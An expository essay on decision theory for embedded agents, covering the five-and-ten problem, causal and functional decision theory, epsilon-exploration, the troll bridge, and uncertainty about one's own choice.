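Causal decision theory values an action by treating it as an intervention. The agent draws a graph of what causes what, finds the node for its own action, and cuts the links between that node and its causes. It then sets the action to "take the ten" and traces the effects forward. The result is $10 whatever the agent's code would have done, because the cut removes the code's influence on the action.

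This solves the five-and-ten problem, but only because someone has already separated the agent from the rest of the world. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a detailed model of the world would contain transistors rather than a single point labeled "action". If some choices take more computation and could overheat the machine, a model without transistors might leave out that risk.

An intervention can also change too little. Suppose two identical programs play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the other program cooperates. Intervening on one program's action leaves p unchanged, so the expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, and defecting is better for any p. But the programs always act alike, so either both get 2 or both get 1. Many decision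 theorists still defend defection, because neither program's action causes the other's. Soares and Fallenstein reply that a designer writing a program to face its own copy should make it cooperate.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes intervening on the output of the decision procedure instead of the physical action, so that both copies change together. However, the output of a fixed program is a mathematical fact, and nobody has a satisfactory account of what else would change if that fact were different. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this problem with an opponent that matches the agent 80% of the time. They also ask how an agent would recognize its own procedure written in another programming language.

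### Trying every action occasionally

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs runs into the same difficulty as a division by zero. The probability of getting $10 given that it takes the ten is

P(takes the ten and gets $10) / P(takes the ten).

If the agent is certain that it won't take the ten, the conditional probability of any payoff given that action is 0/0. Taking each action at random with some small probability (epsilon-exploration) keeps the denominator above zero. It also provides evidence about each action, which a learner with a fixed record can't get for actions missing from the record. An agent that takes the ten at random in 1% of 1,000 rounds will receive $10 about ten times, and can estimate the action's value from those payments.

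The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

An action taken at random during exploration can have different consequences from the same action taken as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. The interviewer might not foresee a single random theft, or might excuse it as an anomaly. The agent could then conclude from exploring that stealing is profitable, even though the interviewer would never hire an agent that stole as a policy.

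### The troll bridge

*Troll Bridge*, a 2019 post by Abram Demski based mostly on results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a case in which both the chicken rule and exploration fail. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for not crossing. A troll blows up the bridge, giving the agent −10, only if the agent crosses for a bad reason. The agent follows a probabilistic chicken rule, which makes it cross if it ever gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll counts this rule as a bad reason to cross.

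Suppose there is a proof that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses anyway. It is certain of whatever it can prove, so it expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It can't have crossed for the payoff, so it must have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, so the agent doesn't cross.

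The agent is certain that crossing would cause an explosion; it isn't weighing a small risk of one against a gain of 10. It would still refuse to cross if the explosion lowered its payoff by only 0.000001. If the troll also punishes random exploration, a similar proof stops an exploring agent. One kind of learner that gradually discovers logical facts may cross safely many times, then find the proof and never cross again.

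A commenter thought the reasoning was sane, since an agent that can cross only if its logic is faulty has good reason not to cross. Demski replied that a chess player considering a move shouldn't assume that making it would prove her insane and that she would therefore play the rest of the game badly. She has to work out where the move leads before she can call it insane. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski adds that an agent that reasons somewhat loosely may escape the proof, though partly by luck.

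Reinforcement learners that don't reason about proofs avoid this problem. A learner could still learn that crossing is bad from a troll that punishes exploration, but one that started out confident enough that crossing is good would keep crossing.

### Uncertainty about one's own choice

People take the $10 without any of these repairs. A natural explanation is that they don't know what they will choose until they have chosen. Jessica Taylor describes a similar view in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020), in which there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, but each action is possible as far as the agent knows while it is still deciding. Conditionals about both bills are informative at that stage and become trivial only later, when the agent no longer needs them.

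The explanation works as long as the agent remains unsure what it will do until it acts. If it becomes certain before then, the spurious conditionals return, and it may take an action only because it was already sure that it would.

A little uncertainty doesn't always solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent 95% confident of being in a five-and-ten problem can still use the usual proof to conclude that taking the ten yields $0 in that 95% of cases. Even if the ten were sure to pay $10 in the other 5%, its expected value would be only $0.50.

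Uncertainty can also make a value well defined but wrong. Suppose a path to the left is worth 5 and a path to the right is worth 10. The agent almost always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, which would reduce its payoff by 100. Its expected payoff given that it goes right is therefore −90, so it goes left. The −90 is accurate for the rare occasions when the agent goes right, but it is the wrong number to use in choosing a path, because an undamaged agent that went right would get 10.

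People can make equally strange predictions about themselves. Someone asked to imagine taking the $5 might think, "I'd have to be blind!" That thought does no harm, because it counts against the worse option. An agent already set on the $5 could think the same about taking the $10, and would then have no reason to change its mind.

Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem because it shows that nobody can yet explain in general how an agent should value actions it won't take, even when it knows everything about its situation and only has to pick the larger sum. They aren't worried that future machines will get stuck deducing their own actions.

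Taylor came to prefer a different account, in which an agent that had acted differently would have had different code. The agent can then imagine the other choice without contradiction, by imagining a world in which its programmers wrote something else. In the comments, Demski objected that such a world might also differ in other ways. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. The most likely world in which its code makes it go right despite that history might be one where going right yields 100. The agent would then go right in the real world and get 5. Taylor agreed that this was a problem, but thought it at least as strange to imagine the code of a known optimizer producing the worse choice.
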